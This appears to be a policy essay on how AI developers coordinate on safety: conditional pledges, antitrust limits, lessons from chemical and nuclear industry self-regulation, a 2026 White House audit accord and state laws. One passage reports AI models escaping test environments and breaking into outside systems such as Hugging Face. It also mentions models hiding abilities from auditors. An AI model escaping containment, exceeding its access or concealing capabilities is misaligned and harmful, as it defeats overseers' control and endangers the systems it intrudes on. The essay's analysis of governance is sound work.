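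Developers relaxed their restrictions on military use in a similar way. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence work that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Each later company could cite the earlier changes, but all four were also responding to the same customer, the US government.

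Because California requires large developers to publish a framework, Anthropic's retreat is unlikely to make the documents disappear, but the law does not require developers to promise to pause. It may even discourage such a promise, since a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework and can reduce that risk by promising less. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance. If other developers now divide their policies in the same way, that will be fairly good evidence that they are copying Anthropic, because no law requires two documents.

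In December 2025, eight frameworks set conditions for halting development. Four belonged to the companies that the Index reviewers criticised, and the others to Microsoft, Nvidia, G42 and Magic, which had not yet retreated. The clearest evidence that the retreat is spreading by example would be if the last four companies dropped their conditions without a change in the law or in their own models' capabilities, especially if they cited Anthropic.

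## Joint commitments, shared audits and legal minimums

A developer that won't adopt a costly safety practice alone may be glad to adopt it together with its rivals. When Anthropic revised its framework, it separated the measures it would take by itself from those it wanted the whole industry to take. Wanting industry-wide measures doesn't commit anyone to them, so either developers have to agree on them and keep the agreement, or a government has to make them compulsory.

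### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge binds nobody until a set number of companies have signed it. In a simple example, six developers each decide whether to hold back new models for outside testing. Testing costs a developer 10. It also saves 3 for every developer, including the one that tests, because an accident at one company would hurt the reputation of the rest. Each developer that skips testing takes 4 in sales from each one that tests.

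| Developers that test | Payoff to each that tests | Payoff to each that skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −27 | 7 |
| 4 | −6 | 28 |
| 5 | 1 | 35 |
| 6 | 8 | – |

Every developer would rather have all six test than none. But each developer gains 27 by skipping the tests, whatever the others do, so no group of early adopters can lead the rest to test by testing first.

If a pledge takes effect only when all six developers sign, a developer that refuses no longer gets 35. Its refusal releases the other five, and everyone gets 0. If it signs, it gets 8.

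A lower minimum works less well. With a minimum of five, the five signers would get 1 each and the sixth developer would get 35, so each developer would wait for the others to sign. With a minimum of four, the signers could lose 6 each, which is worse than having no pledge.

Requiring all six signatures avoids both problems but gives every company a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar weakness. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. A pledge that required DeepSeek's signature would give DeepSeek the same kind of bargaining power.

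Developers that sign can also still gain by cheating. Once the pledge is in force, a developer that secretly skips its test gets 35 instead of 8. A penalty has to exceed 27 to deter this, or 81 if the chance of detection is only one in three.

### What competition law allows

The US Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat an agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself, but weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition. A joint promise to run certain evaluations looks like a standard, but one to release nothing for six months looks much more like an agreement to restrict output.

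Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down because competing to build AI quickly is dangerous.

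Competition authorities also have good reason to watch safety agreements, because rivals can use them to limit their safety work. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on a set of evaluations and then stop improving them.

The agreements with the least antitrust risk specify a safety test and let each company set its own prices and release dates. For anything stronger, companies would need legal protection, which a president's signature on an informal agreement doesn't provide. The US government provided such protection in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to shield companies from antitrust claims while they coordinated supplies of medical equipment.

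### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They mostly graded their own progress, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

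King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

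That could partly reflect which companies joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But their companion study found that the programme substantially reduced accidents. Members apparently followed the codes best where they had the most to lose themselves, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

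Responsible Care is a standard example of symbolic adoption, or adoption on paper only. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a company in goodwill, and the promised changes cost 20. If nobody checks, the company joins and changes nothing. Even if it were certain to be expelled for this, it wouldn't comply, since it would lose only the 5. This hurts the companies that do comply, because membership no longer distinguishes them from those that don't.

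AI safety frameworks could fail in the same way if buyers and officials give every company that publishes one the same credit.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear companies built a much stricter system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that executives feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant.

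About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of around 20 specialists, including staff borrowed from other companies. They watch people work for about two weeks and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's assembled chief executives, so an executive with a failing plant has to face their peers.

Insurance, regulation and liability law reinforced the peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and charged less for plants with good grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. Federal law also requires each reactor owner to help pay for damages from a serious accident at any other company's plant. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor. In the earlier formula, this moves part of *e*, the harm to others, into *b*, the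 company's own losses.

INPO needed that support at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that it had criticised for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and its top executives left in 1988.

In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. INPO wasn't the only cause of this improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and an idle reactor costs its owner a lot of money. Since every company joined INPO, researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. And inspectors can miss serious problems. INPO and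 the NRC both failed to catch the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to copy. In the 1980s most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could show one another how they ran a plant without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so OpenAI would be unlikely to let an Anthropic engineer spend two weeks watching its researchers. An AI inspectorate would therefore need its own staff, and rules on what they could tell other developers.

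### Promises with a penalty

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let two developers promise to be careful before they race. The commitment counts only if both make it. The other developer or an outside institution then slows down a developer that breaks its commitment, but one that refused to commit can be careless without penalty.

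At moderate levels of risk, the most successful strategy is for a developer to commit to safety practices, follow them if the other developer also commits, and punish the other developer if it breaks its promise. If the other developer refuses to commit, the first also skips the safety practices, so the other gains no lead by refusing.

The payoffs in the 2021 model imply that, in the short race for a large prize, the committing strategy beats open refusal once carelessness carries more than a 33% chance of ruin. The threshold for caution without commitments or sanctions is 78%.

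Developers that commit to safety and then cheat are a bigger problem than those that openly refuse. A careless developer moves 1.5 steps a round, and punishment cuts this to 0.5. If punishing slows the careful developer from 1 step a round to 0.7, the careful developer still wins. If punishing slows it by a full step, it stops moving and the cheat wins at 0.5 steps a round. Han and colleagues found that some cheats can survive when punishing slows the punisher this much. An outside institution can punish without losing ground because it isn't in the race, and it produced similar results in their model.

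The model makes enforcement look easier than it would be. It assumes that developers always discover cheating after one round. It also has them race in pairs, so a developer can be careful with one rival and careless with another. A real developer competes with all its rivals using the same AI systems, so a single company that refuses to commit could lead five committed developers to become careless too. The public would want the agreement to prevent this.

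### The White House accord

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, these failures gave rival companies a common problem.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. So Meta, which had been late to adopt safety frameworks, initiated the first joint audit commitment.

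Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.

2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

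3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.

4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, though the White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. No Chinese developer signed either.

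The accord didn't depend on a minimum number of signatures, and the companies could sign without one because it required fairly little of them. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

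The original text had no dates either. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical controls |
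| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. The auditors may also start a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim to" hold the board meeting.

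### Who audits, against what, and for whom

The accord doesn't define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to its least risky systems, and still keep its promise. The gap Desai describes is real, even though she runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

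Qualified auditors are also hard to find and agree on. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Many people who can test frontier models come from this movement, so excluding them would leave few with the right experience. Accounting and security firms can examine a company's controls but may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Desai suggests that audits need both kinds of expertise.

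No established standard covers everything in the accord. The American accountants' institute and the company behind AIUC-1 now offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 as a combined audit, but it has the same gaps on weapons and the theft of model weights as its two parts. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write their own standards. They have the technical knowledge to do so, but they also have an obvious interest in standards they can already pass. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko also points out that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

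Under the accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish them or show them to its rivals. INPO also keeps its grades secret, but the people who see them can do something about a bad one:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
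| Who sees the findings | The company and its trade association | All members' chief executives, and the insurer | A committee of the company's board |
| What a bad result costs | Almost nothing | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the risk of a shutdown | Nothing specified |

The accord requires more outside checking than Responsible Care did, but adds no penalties. A modest improvement would be to publish each auditor's name, the systems it examined and whether the company had fixed the problems the auditor found. Developers could then at least see whether their rivals had kept the agreement, without learning how to attack those rivals' systems.

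OpenAI moved first, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the November agreements as a way of meeting the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes that they are a step towards keeping it.

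Altman promised that OpenAI would match a rival's costly practice. If the company goes no further than the accord, this weaker joint commitment will have had the perverse effect of giving OpenAI an easier target.

### What the law requires

A law can cover companies that would never sign a pledge, and it can fine those that break it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the main laws and proposals up to June 2026. Most require developers to publish a safety framework, assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and protect model weights. They differ most on outside checks:

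| Measure | Outside testing or audits | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
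| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Because so few evaluators are available, developers could use the second exception often.

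These laws turned only some of the early adopters' practices into minimum requirements. CSIS finds that bills close to what the industry already did became law, while more demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the newer bills don't include its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators in California and New York put outside audits in their bills, then removed them after the industry objected. Several developers already allowed outside testing, so early adoption evidently isn't enough to make a practice law when it is expensive or exposes a company to criticism.

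Some states have also started to settle who can audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on some of the bills, describes two California laws passed in 2026. One has a state agency convene groups to set standards for auditors. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. If the register works, it could supply part of what the White House accord lacks.

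Fines in the American laws are small for companies of this size. The delay in the earlier example cost a developer $200 million a month, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals less than four hours of delay. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The American laws therefore rely more on publicity and on the lawsuits that a disclosed violation might provoke.

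Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares stronger measures that Congress is considering. All three main proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

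None of these had become law by early December 2026. Required approval would affect competition the most, because every developer it covered would have to wait. A careful company would then lose much less business by testing thoroughly. Anthropic said it lacked this protection when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Weak standards and powerful companies

One objection to legislating early is that a weak standard may last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early policy choices can shape a technology's development for a long time. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as a "minimum common denominator". If Congress passed only those measures and overrode state laws, as the Trump administration has proposed, developers would have little reason to accept anything stricter.

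So far the states have moved in the other direction. California made audits optional in 2025, and Illinois required them a year later, so a modest first law didn't prevent a stronger one. Waiting also has a downside, since companies form habits and build products whether or not a law exists. The argument works better against overriding state laws than against passing early ones.

The other objection is that rules favour large companies. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with annual sales of $500 million 0.4% of its revenue, but one with sales of $20 billion only 0.01%. Large companies also help write the rules. The same few developers advised lawmakers in the United States and Europe, and Zuckerberg drafted the accord that now applies to Meta.

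Legislators have dealt with the cost by exempting smaller companies. SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. CSIS cites estimates that only three models were above that computing threshold in May 2026. The count is probably too low, because developers rarely publish these figures and because Anthropic has written a framework to comply with the law even though it made none of the three models.

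But the exemption leaves a gap because smaller models can also be dangerous, as California's governor argued when he vetoed SB 1047. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower and lets officials apply the rules to individual models below it. That seems a better compromise, since it exempts most small companies but can still cover a dangerous model from one of them.

Self-interest could also help extend the rules. A developer that has to pay for a yearly audit in Illinois gains if the law makes its competitors pay for one too, so it may support a national requirement it would have opposed before. Legislators should welcome that support but be careful about letting the company decide what the audit covers.
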